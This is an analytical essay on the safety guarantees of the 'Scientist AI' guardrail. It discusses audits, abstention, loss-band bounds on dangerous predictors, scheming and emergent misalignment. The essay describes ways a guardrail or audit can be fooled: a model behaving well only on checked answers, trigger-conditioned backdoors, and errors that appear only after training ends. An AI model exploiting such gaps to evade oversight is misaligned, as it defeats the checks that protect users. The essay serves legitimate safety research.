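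Whether a small t is enough depends on how many conditions failures need. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has studied this for ordinary software. In one of its examples, a failure needs two conditions: altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2. One or two variables caused most failures, and larger groups caused progressively fewer. For a web server, single values triggered roughly 40% of failures, and groups of up to three triggered almost 90%. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved at most six variables. If no failure involves more than t variables, testing all combinations of t values is, as NIST puts it, "in some sense equivalent to exhaustive testing".

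A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research shows the same pattern in ten systems, including browsers, servers and databases, and suggests a reason for it. A program's behaviour changes at its branches, the points where the code that runs next depends on one or more conditions. Among 7,685 branching expressions in aircraft software, the number of conditions per branch was distributed similarly to the number of factors per failure.

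A neural network has no such list of branches, and its answer can depend a little on every part of the query. Some of its mistakes could still resemble software faults. For example, a predictor that treats do(sprinkler = on) as an observation gives a wrong answer when a query combines that intervention with an observation of wet grass, and an array of strength 2 would reveal the error. A predictor that misses one interaction between two medical tests has an equally simple fault.

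Other mistakes appear only in questions with many conditions. The hallway light with 40 switches is on exactly when an odd number of them are up, so a predictor that always answers 0.5 is wrong only when all 40 switch positions are known. A random test of the kind above reveals all of them with probability (2/3)⁴⁰, or about one in 11 million, so the 20,000 tests that cover every combination of six conditions would miss this mistake more than 99% of the time. The limit of six comes from programs that people wrote, so for a predictor it is a hypothesis to test. An array of strength 6 needs few enough tests to be worth using anyway, but passing it doesn't rule out failures on longer combinations.

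### The accuracy guarantee of the Scientist AI

The 2026 design guarantees accuracy on average under λ. Assumption 4.13 of Bengio and colleagues is that the predictor converges to the posterior on deployment queries. This means that, as training continues, a tolerance δ shrinks to zero, and so does the share of λ on which the predictor's answer differs from the posterior by more than δ.

Proposition 4.14 derives what Bengio and colleagues call epistemic caution, which means that confident errors become rare. At level ρ = 0.1, for example, the predictor makes a confident error if it answers above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. Either way, the answer is off by more than 0.05, so once δ is smaller than 0.05, every confident error is among the large gaps that Assumption 4.13 makes rare. The proof is correct, but it is short because the assumption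 already contains almost all of the conclusion.

If J is the average squared error under π and C is the maximum density ratio of λ to π, then queries with an error above δ make up at most C·J/δ² of λ. The query family is finite, so C is finite if π gives every query some weight, and the assumption then holds in the limit as J goes to zero. At J = 0.0001 and δ = 0.05, however, the bound is 0.04·C. This is 4% if training and deployment match perfectly (C = 1), but it reaches 100% at C = 25 and no longer rules anything out.

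In Remark 4.15, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that, after finite training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some queries that have little weight under λ. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests it under new conditions. Such queries become rarer as training continues, and they suggest extra caution, such as wider intervals, where safety is at stake.

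How rare overconfident answers are also depends on who is asking. A user who finds one can repeat the question until it makes up a large part of λ. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries from their guarantees. But even without an adversary, changing the predictor changes some of the queries it receives, because their guardrail builds its queries from the predictor's proposed answers.

Suppose the posterior probability of a serious harm is one in a hundred and the predictor answers one in a million. This isn't a confident error for ρ = 0.1, because the posterior is below 0.1. The proposition covers every ρ, so such errors must also become rare eventually, but it gives no rate. A guardrail for rare harms needs a much smaller ρ, and therefore more accurate answers.

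### A minimum weight for safety queries

Requirement 5.17 addresses part of this problem by requiring safety queries, the harm queries that the guardrail uses, to make up at least a share τ of the training distribution π. Their average squared error, weighted as in training, is then at most J/τ, which is 0.001 when τ = 0.1 and J = 0.0001.

But the result is another average. Suppose a million safety queries share this weight equally. The predictor could then be completely wrong about 1,000 of them, answering almost 0 where the posterior is almost 1, and still satisfy the bound. If those 1,000 concern the same kind of situation, and that situation arises often in deployment, the guardrail will fail often. (A separate theorem about the sparsity of dangerous predictors is meant to show that training is unlikely to produce the particular errors a harmful plan needs.)

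Even with perfect accuracy on every safety query, the guardrail could let risk build up over many releases, because it judges each one separately. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold α. Suppose α is 0.01 and 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds by just under that amount. If the increases add up, the total is about 10, which turns a probability of one in a million into about 2%. In Remark 5.28, Bengio and colleagues therefore require the whole sequence of releases to stay within a limit, and note that developers must check or assume this separately. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases as one option.

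### Declining to answer

Selective classification, which goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, lets a classifier abstain on inputs it might get wrong. For example, a designer can fix a confidence threshold and release only the answers above it. If the system then answers 8,000 of 10,000 test queries and gets them all right, the failure rate among answered queries is at most about 3/8,000. This bound again assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, because a network can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar queries.

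*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) removed that assumption. Its method guarantees few errors on new queries from any distribution, and even on queries an adversary chose after inspecting the trained classifier. The method requires a batch of the new queries, without their answers, to determine which ones to reject.

For example, suppose a drug is safe only within some unknown range of doses, and trials found 40 and 60 milligrams safe but 20 and 90 unsafe. Then every dose between 40 and 60 must be safe, and every dose below 20 or above 90 must be unsafe. If we decline to answer for doses between 20 and 40 or between 60 and 90, we make no errors, whatever doses people ask about.

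Now suppose every dose in the trials was unsafe. The safe range could still lie in any one gap between those doses, and we can't reject all the gaps without rejecting nearly every query. Instead, we reject only the gaps that contain more than k of the new queries and answer "unsafe" everywhere else. The safe range lies in only one gap, so we make at most k errors.

Goldwasser and colleagues' general algorithm, Rejectron, works in the same way for any limited class of rules:

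1. Choose a rule h from the class that fits all the training answers.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on the training queries but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new queries.
3. Reject every query on which the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining queries until no such rule exists.

Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new queries, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training queries. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new queries, the correct rule would qualify in step 2 and the algorithm would continue. So when it stops, the error rate on the batch is at most ε. The algorithm also never rejects a training query, so it will rarely reject other queries from the same distribution.

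The strength of the guarantee depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the size of the largest set of queries on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For ranges of doses, d is 2. With n training queries and n new ones, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a share ε of further queries from the training distribution are rejected and at most a share 2ε of those from the new distribution receive wrong answers, where

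ε = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 2, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.015. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many queries, whereas about twice as many would be enough in ordinary learning, where the training and test distributions match. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no method can do substantially better.

The size of the query space still affects the bound through the VC dimension d. For the doctor with 40 tests, a class that allows every pattern of yes-or-no answers has d = 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, and the bound is useless even with 10¹⁵ training queries. To get ε down to 0.1 with that many queries, d must be at most about 35 billion. Because of the no-free-lunch problem, we still need to assume that the correct answers have some structure, but we no longer have to assume that training included queries like the new ones.

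The guarantee also does not limit how often the system abstains on new queries. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the system rejects a share r of training-type queries, then rejected queries with a density ratio of at most Λ make up at most Λ·r of all new queries. With r = 0.015 and Λ = 10, that limit is 15%. For the hospital that always orders all 50 tests, the system could decline every query. With this system, a large shift between training and deployment leads to missing answers instead of wrong ones, which is an improvement where giving no answer is safe.

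The theorem covers yes-or-no answers, such as whether the posterior probability of a harm exceeds 1%, and assumes that some rule in the class is always right. If the best rule has an error rate η, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections below the order of √η. When η is one in 10,000, for example, the combined rate can be about one in 100. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, points out that any meaningful learning requires some relationship between training and test answers.

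In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of their algorithm rejected mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it accepted. They advise against using the method where rejections would fall mainly on one group of people. For example, a medical predictor that rejected most questions about patients with rare conditions would make few errors, but it would fail those patients, who have the fewest alternatives.

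### Assuming the worst plausible theory

A guardrail can also use disagreement among theories to decide when to abstain. Because nobody can test every pair of query and output, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes calculating a bound on the probability of harm for each output at run time.

Suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 0.85 and predicts a 0.1% risk of harm, while another has a posterior probability of 0.15 and predicts a 20% risk. The probability-weighted average risk is about 3%. The cautious method multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its predicted risk and chooses the theory with the largest product. The products are 0.00085 and 0.03, so the guardrail uses the second theory's 20% estimate.

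If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the true theory has a positive prior probability, then after enough observations the true risk never exceeds the chosen theory's risk estimate. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed. Computing the bound requires the posterior probabilities and each theory's risk estimate for the situation in question. If a network supplies these numbers, its errors on unfamiliar queries can make the bound false.

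### Asking for help

If declining to answer has serious drawbacks, the system can ask someone who knows the answer. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations and can ask a mentor for help. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance is the product of these. The aim is to do almost as well as the mentor over the whole run while asking less and less often. This requirement is much stronger than a low average failure rate, because a tiny risk at every step can make catastrophe nearly certain over a long run.

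Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization: if the mentor's action was right in one situation, it is almost as good in a similar one. They prove that this assumption isn't enough to guarantee that an agent avoids catastrophe. Suppose the situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and the safe action in each section is independent of the others. An agent that has asked about only a few sections has to guess in the rest, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Under local generalization, a wrong guess carries on average at most about a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe (if we set the constant in the assumption to 1). But over a million steps the agent makes about 500,000 wrong guesses, and its probability of avoiding catastrophe falls to about e^(−12.5), or four in a million, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

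The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's behaviour also comes from a limited class of rules, such as one with a finite VC dimension, and the situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. The agent then mostly follows rules that have agreed with the mentor so far, and asks for help when the situation is too far from every case in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. As the number of steps grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help go to zero.

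Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2k+1)) and the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks like T^(−1/(4k+2)), where k is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

| Dimensions (k) | Extra risk factor after a billion steps | Share of steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.77 | 88% |

These numbers show only how the bounds scale, but with 40 dimensions, halving the extra risk factor would take about 2⁸¹ times as many steps. So the guarantee doesn't require covering every situation in advance, but in the worst case the agent has to ask about exponentially many of them later.

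Similarity is also hard to define for a predictor. In the garden and lamp examples, one extra condition could change an answer completely, so a useful distance measure would sometimes have to place queries that differ in a single condition far apart. Plaut calls the requirement that the algorithm compute distances perfectly unrealistic. The mentor could be a slow calculation instead of a person, but some queries, such as those about an unbroken cipher, have no available mentor.

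Experiments with game-playing agents support this concern. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. They then let the agent hand control to an expert. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. One of the best methods was a simple rule that asked for help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. Plaut suspects that the detectors failed because moving a small coin is a subtler change than those they were designed to find.

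Language models have some ability to detect their own uncertainty. Plaut reports that in multiple-choice tests of 15 models, the probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether that answer was right, although models trained for chat were poorly calibrated. Such signals can reduce errors, but they don't guarantee a bound on errors for unfamiliar queries.

### Random audits

Suppose a system gives a billion answers, and we choose a million of them at random and check each one thoroughly. If all are correct, the 3/N bound lets us be 95% confident that at most about 3,000 of the other answers are wrong. We don't need to know λ, and the bound holds even if the queries changed during the year or users looked for weak spots, because the random choice makes the audited answers representative of the rest.

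In practice, the training and deployment distributions never match exactly. A model could, for example, detect from the date that training is over. Auditing deployed answers is a way to make the distributions of audited and unaudited answers match, so that the ordinary statistical argument, which assumes matching distributions, applies to them. This is the match that matters for safety. A match between training and deployment is still useful because it makes the network more likely to pass the audit.

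The bound holds only if the system cannot predict which answers we will check, since it could otherwise behave well only on those. The checks must also be reliable, which is again difficult without a trusted world model. And the bound covers only the period of the audit, so later queries need new audits.

Checking a justification could take less work than finding the correct answer independently. Auditors could ask the system to explain a randomly chosen answer, or have two systems debate it, and reject the answer if the explanation depends on something irrelevant, such as the date. But this assumes that an argument that convinces the auditor is correct, and a capable system might find persuasive arguments for false answers.

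Audits are also weak against very rare failures. A model that gives a catastrophic answer at random with probability 1/(10N) on each query passes N checks without a failure about 90% of the time. If it then answers 10N further queries, the probability of at least one catastrophic answer is about 63%. This is consistent with the 3/N bound, because the model's failure rate is thirty times lower, but a low average rate is not enough if one failure is intolerable.

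Even extensive auditing can miss a few failures. If we check a random half of all answers and find no failures, we can be 95% confident only that there were fewer than five. A single catastrophic answer has an even chance of being in the half we didn't check. We can audit a larger share of the highest-stakes answers if we can identify them in advance. But to guarantee that no answer is catastrophic by auditing alone, we would have to check every answer before releasing it.

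## Could harmful errors hide among the queries never trained on?

A predictor can be wrong about an enormous number of queries and still look almost perfect. If the queries it gets wrong have total weight ε under the training-query distribution π, they add at most ε to J. The probability that N test queries drawn from π include none of them is (1 − ε)^N, or about e^(−εN) when ε is small.

| Weight of the wrong answers (ε) | Chance of passing a million tests | Chance of passing a billion tests |
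|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 10⁻⁷ | 90% | practically zero |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 37% |
| 10⁻¹² | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

Such a set can be huge. With interventions, 100 variables have 1.6 × 10⁷¹ queries. If π weights them equally, a set with weight 10⁻¹² contains about 10⁵⁹ of them. A set with almost no weight in training can still matter in deployment. For example, next year's harm queries will mention people, products and events that don't exist yet.

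A low loss and a clean test record therefore don't rule out a dangerous predictor. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce one, partly because of the size of the query space. A harmful plan needs particular errors on many queries, and very few of the ways a predictor can be wrong have that pattern. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

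### Loss bands

The designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is dangerous if letting the guardrail use the predictor's harm estimates to decide which answers to release raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The probabilities come from the posterior Pₙ, so a predictor can't pass by underestimating its own danger.

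The argument is about harms that take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues leave out deliberate misuse and harm from isolated honest mistakes.

Next, they sort all predictors into narrow bands according to their loss J. Training starts from randomly chosen network settings, and this random choice gives each possible predictor some initial probability. Two numbers then describe the danger:

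- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialization.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of a band.

By Theorem 5.26, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad · R_shell at every step of training. An example with three bands and C_bad = 10 shows why.

| Loss band | Dangerous share at initialization | Largest dangerous share after training | Probability that training ends in this band |
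|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in a million | 10 in a million | 0.1 |
| Medium | 2 in a million | 20 in a million | 0.3 |
| Low | 4 in a million | 40 in a million | 0.6 |

The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.6 × 40 = 31 in a million. R_shell is 4 in a million, so the theorem's bound is 40 in a million. In general,

P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | band) · P(band) ≤ Σ C_bad · R_shell · P(band) = C_bad · R_shell,

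because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1.

The proof is correct, but the bound's usefulness depends on R_shell and C_bad. The query family is finite and answers have fixed precision, so there are finitely many predictors. Some finite C_bad therefore always exists, provided that training can't reach predictors that initialization could never produce, which Bengio and colleagues assume. But if R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is a million, the bound is 1 and excludes nothing.

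R_shell is also hard to picture. A network with random settings almost never has a low loss, so random sampling would almost never find the networks in the low bands at initialization. Applying the theorem requires knowing what share of those networks is dangerous.

### Ten thousand errors in the same direction

Bengio and colleagues suggest why R_shell should be small with an example in which a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm H is severe psychological damage to many users who were healthy at first. To cause it, the chatbot must influence each user gradually, and the guardrail must wrongly accept many of its messages. Suppose there are 100 users with 100 safety-critical messages each, and 1% of the predictors in a band wrongly accept any given message. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that wrongly accepted all 10,000 messages would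 be 0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000).

They add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of predictors that have the whole pattern.

An earlier version of the argument used Go. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) supposes that about one move in a hundred is good and that a game takes about a hundred moves, so a player who moves at random finds a winning line with probability 0.01^100 = 10^(−200). Bengio proposes the logarithm of this number as a measure of agency, and argues that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors.

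Appendix B of the 2026 paper makes the idea more precise. For a given band, it bounds the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous by

exp(K + K_μ + ln N − d·Ψ).

Here d is roughly the number of possible queries, Ψ measures how strongly the geometry of the band works against coordinated errors, and N is the number of different error patterns that would cause the harm. K_μ and K correct for initial settings and training, respectively, that favour dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to grow only with m, the number of errors that must be coordinated. In the chatbot example, m is 10,000, while d is astronomically large. As long as Ψ doesn't shrink too much, d·Ψ is much larger than the other terms, and more possible queries make a dangerous predictor less likely.

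But Ψ can shrink as d grows. In the appendix's simplest case, a predictor's errors form a vector with one coordinate per query, and every direction is equally likely. A predictor is dangerous if at least a share v of the vector's squared length lies in the m coordinates that matter for the harm. If v stays fixed, the probability of danger does fall exponentially with d.

A harmful plan, however, needs errors of a certain *size*, whatever share of the total they make up. Suppose π weights all queries equally, J is an average squared error of 0.0001, and the harm requires errors of about 0.2 on 10,000 particular queries. The squared error on those queries must then be 0.04, or 400 times the average. Adding more queries leaves this ratio unchanged but lowers v in proportion. For large d, the bound becomes

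exp(−(m/2) · (400 − 1 − ln 400)),

which is about 10^(−850,000) whether there are a billion queries or 10⁷¹. The exponent grows with the number of errors the plan needs. Beyond a certain point, the size of the query family adds almost nothing.

(This calculation corrects a slip in the appendix, which has the two arguments of a divergence in the wrong order. With two relevant coordinates out of 1,000 and v = 0.02, the exact probability is 0.98^499, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, but the printed formula gives an upper bound below 10⁻⁶.)

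A probability of 10^(−850,000) would still be smaller than we need. But that figure depends on every direction being equally likely, so that we can learn nothing about the error on one query from the error on another.

### One cause for many errors

Networks differ because they have far fewer adjustable settings than there are queries. A network with a trillion settings of 16 bits each can be in 2^(1.6 × 10¹³) states. If all states are equally likely at initialization, the dangerous share of a band is either zero or at least 2^(−1.6 × 10¹³). So if the band contains any dangerous network, the exponent of that share can't be proportional to 10⁷¹ queries.

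More importantly, the same settings produce all of a network's answers, so one feature can cause errors on many queries. Suppose one feature causes all 10,000 errors in the chatbot example, and 1% of the predictors in the band have it. The dangerous share is then about 0.01.

| Independent causes behind the 10,000 errors | Share of predictors that make all of them |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10^(−20,000) |
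| 100 | 10^(−200) |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 0.01 |

Even a rare common cause can make it far more likely that all the errors occur together. Suppose one predictor in a thousand has a general tendency to underestimate harm and makes each error with probability 99.9%. The others make each error independently with probability 0.9%. Any given error still occurs in about 1% of predictors, as in the original example, but about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of all predictors make all 10,000 errors.

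The Go example has the same weakness. A program that wins one game through skill will usually win the next one too, so the wins aren't independent, and we can't multiply the probabilities for a thousand games to get 10^(−200,000).

All 10,000 errors could have a single cause. The guardrail blocks a release only if it raises the estimated log-odds of harm by at least α. If the predictor's estimate of harm doesn't depend on whether the system releases the answer, the estimated increase is always zero, and the guardrail allows every release for any α above zero.

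Training might not quickly correct a predictor that ignores the release of its answers, because most answers are harmless and ignoring their release then causes little error. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and releasing the answer has a 30% chance of causing harm. Suppose the flawed predictor puts that chance at 1%. If safety queries make up 10% of π and one in 10,000 of them is about such a release, the flaw adds only 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.29², or less than one millionth, to J.

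Appendix B suggests that starting a network with answers near 0.5 biases it away from danger, since a dangerous underestimate must be far below 0.5. That would be true if the guardrail blocked any answer with a high estimated probability of harm, but under the rule above, a network that answers 0.5 to everything blocks nothing. Designers could deal with this by adding a limit on the absolute probability of harm and training more on harmful releases, but they would have to do the same for every other common cause that matters.

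A sustained pattern of dangerous errors need not add much to J, although Bengio and colleagues also describe such a pattern as "high-loss". If 10¹² safety queries share 10% of π equally, 10,000 completely wrong answers add only 10⁻⁹ to J.

### The same count applied to correct answers

Counting possible networks has misled people in the other direction too. Some researchers have argued that training will probably produce schemers, AI systems that behave well in training so they can pursue hidden goals later, because more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behaviour. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objects that an argument with the same structure would lead to the false conclusion that neural networks always memorize their training data and fail on anything new.

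The objection also applies to the chatbot calculation. Suppose a predictor's answers to 10,000 unfamiliar queries were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that every answer falls within 0.005 of the corresponding posterior answer (none of which is very close to 0 or 1) is again 0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000). By this reasoning, training would almost never produce an accurate predictor.

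Restricting the count to a low-loss band doesn't help with queries of negligible weight, because a low J barely constrains the answers to them. The Scientist AI's accuracy on those queries depends on the network answering many of them correctly for the same underlying reason. Its designers therefore can't assume that wrong answers are unconnected.

### Does training favour dangerous predictors?

Even if R_shell is tiny, C_bad could be large. Bengio and colleagues expect C_bad to be small because of consequence-invariance, the requirement that training never reward a predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who is rewarded for accurately forecasting a match and could succeed by predicting defeat and then playing badly. The Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset, so its predictor can't lower its loss by influencing events.

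Formally, the requirement is a symmetry. If we rearrange possible futures without changing the past or any prior probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its rearranged counterpart the same way.

One of the paper's examples is a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time, with a published forecast influencing the direction. If a predictor with the symmetry pushes the marker right at −3, it must push it left equally hard at +3. It can therefore steer the marker from both sides towards 0, which is its own mirror image, but not towards +5.

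The protection thus depends on whether a harm has equally probable counterparts among the rearranged futures, and Bengio and colleagues say they don't analyse how many counterparts there are. It isn't obvious what would count as a counterpart to lasting psychological damage to a hundred people. In addition, the requirement applies to the training process, so an individual predictor can still make lopsided errors during training.

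Consequence-invariance removes one source of harmful errors, but training could still favour a flaw such as ignoring whether an answer is released, because a predictor with that flaw does well on most queries. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental correlations in the term K, which measures how well gradients, curvature and other information available to the optimizer could identify dangerous predictors. They give reasons to expect K to be modest, but don't estimate it for an actual network.

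### Emergent misalignment

Experiments show that training a language model on a narrow subject can change its answers on many unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, or trained them a little further, on examples of insecure computer code. The models then also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), later work produced the same effect with training data about medicine, finance and extreme sports, even when fine-tuning made only a small, restricted change to the model's settings.

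Some of the unrelated errors appear to share a cause inside the network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes earlier work in which training models on different narrow datasets shifted their internal activity in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction at every layer of one model, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 17% to 0.25%.

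This direction may not control all of the misaligned behavior. Removing it from just the change that fine-tuning made to the model reduced misaligned answers only from 17% to 13%. The researchers who found the direction also cautioned that the full representation could be more complex.

The effect varies across questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, hoping to find models that learned the narrow task equally well without the broader damage. None of the strong runs had better overall alignment at a similar or lower training loss, so in these experiments a good fit to the narrow task didn't select for harmless behaviour elsewhere.

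This is evidence against treating 10,000 errors as 10,000 separate accidents. It also bears on C_bad. Ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of insecure code made harmful answers on other subjects more common, even though the training gave no signal about real-world consequences and so no reward for harming anyone.

The experiments differ from the Scientist AI in ways that favour Bengio and colleagues' position. The Scientist AI's training contains no signal in favour of harm. Insecure code would enter its dataset as a record that somebody wrote it, and the predictor would have to explain that record, whereas Betley's models learned to produce such code themselves. The predictor also doesn't start from a pre-trained language model, which has already learned to imitate all kinds of people.

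In one of Betley's comparisons, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the broad misalignment did not appear. This supports the idea that context matters. But a predictor that forecasts human behaviour still has to represent malicious people internally, and nobody has shown that training it on records keeps those representations from distorting its other answers.

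### Looking for dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues concede that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice, so they propose trying to refute claims that the values are small. Researchers would train many predictors independently, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many within a narrow range of loss would refute the claim that R_shell is small, at least if training hasn't made dangerous predictors much more common in that range. The claim could still be false if researchers found none, because a search can miss dangerous predictors.

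Even a perfect search would give only a weak guarantee. By the 3/N rule, 300 independent training runs without a dangerous predictor would only bound the probability of producing one at about 1%, and each run might cost as much as training a leading AI model. Researchers also can't simply look up which predictors are dangerous, because the definition uses the posterior probability of harm over a whole deployment, which is the kind of quantity the predictor is meant to estimate.

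Smaller experiments could still test whether, among networks with similar losses, gradients, curvature or the state of the optimizer predict which ones belong to a stand-in for the dangerous set, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. If they do, K is large and training may be able to favour that set. Such experiments could also measure how strongly errors on different harm queries are correlated, which would replace the 1% figure and the independence assumption with data.

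Readers who reject the assumption about C_bad can use a simpler result in Appendix A. If the predictor converges to the posterior, and a guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe over the whole deployment, the trained system becomes safe in the limit. This result needs neither R_shell nor C_bad, but it gives no bound for any predictor that a finite training run produces.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier result by Bengio's group, which bounds harm using the most cautious plausible theory. The bound assumes that the true theory is among the candidates, and the essay argues that checking this would take the same knowledge of the world that the guarantee was meant to supply. Theorem 5.26 has a similar difficulty, because showing that C_bad is small means showing that training doesn't favour dangerous predictors.

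The counting argument makes it implausible that thousands of unrelated mistakes would happen to serve the same plan. Mistakes with a common cause are more likely, but they are often easier to find because they affect more queries. For example, a million random tests will almost certainly catch a flaw that shows up in one query in 100,000.

The hardest case is errors with a common cause that takes effect only under a condition missing from the tests. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present, and its broader misalignment also appeared only with the trigger. A predictor could develop a similar dependence by accident, for example by making errors only when the date is after the end of training. Those errors would have almost no weight in the tests but could affect every harm query in use. Random audits of deployed answers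 would cover such queries, though possibly only after the first harmful release.

A second safeguard can help if it fails for different reasons. *AI Safety* (2026) endorses the Scientist AI as a guardrail but recommends combining it with partly independent controls. If the predictor and another control each have a 1% chance of a flaw that lets the harmful messages through, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If learning from the same data means that either both have the flaw or neither does, the chance that both fail is still 1%.
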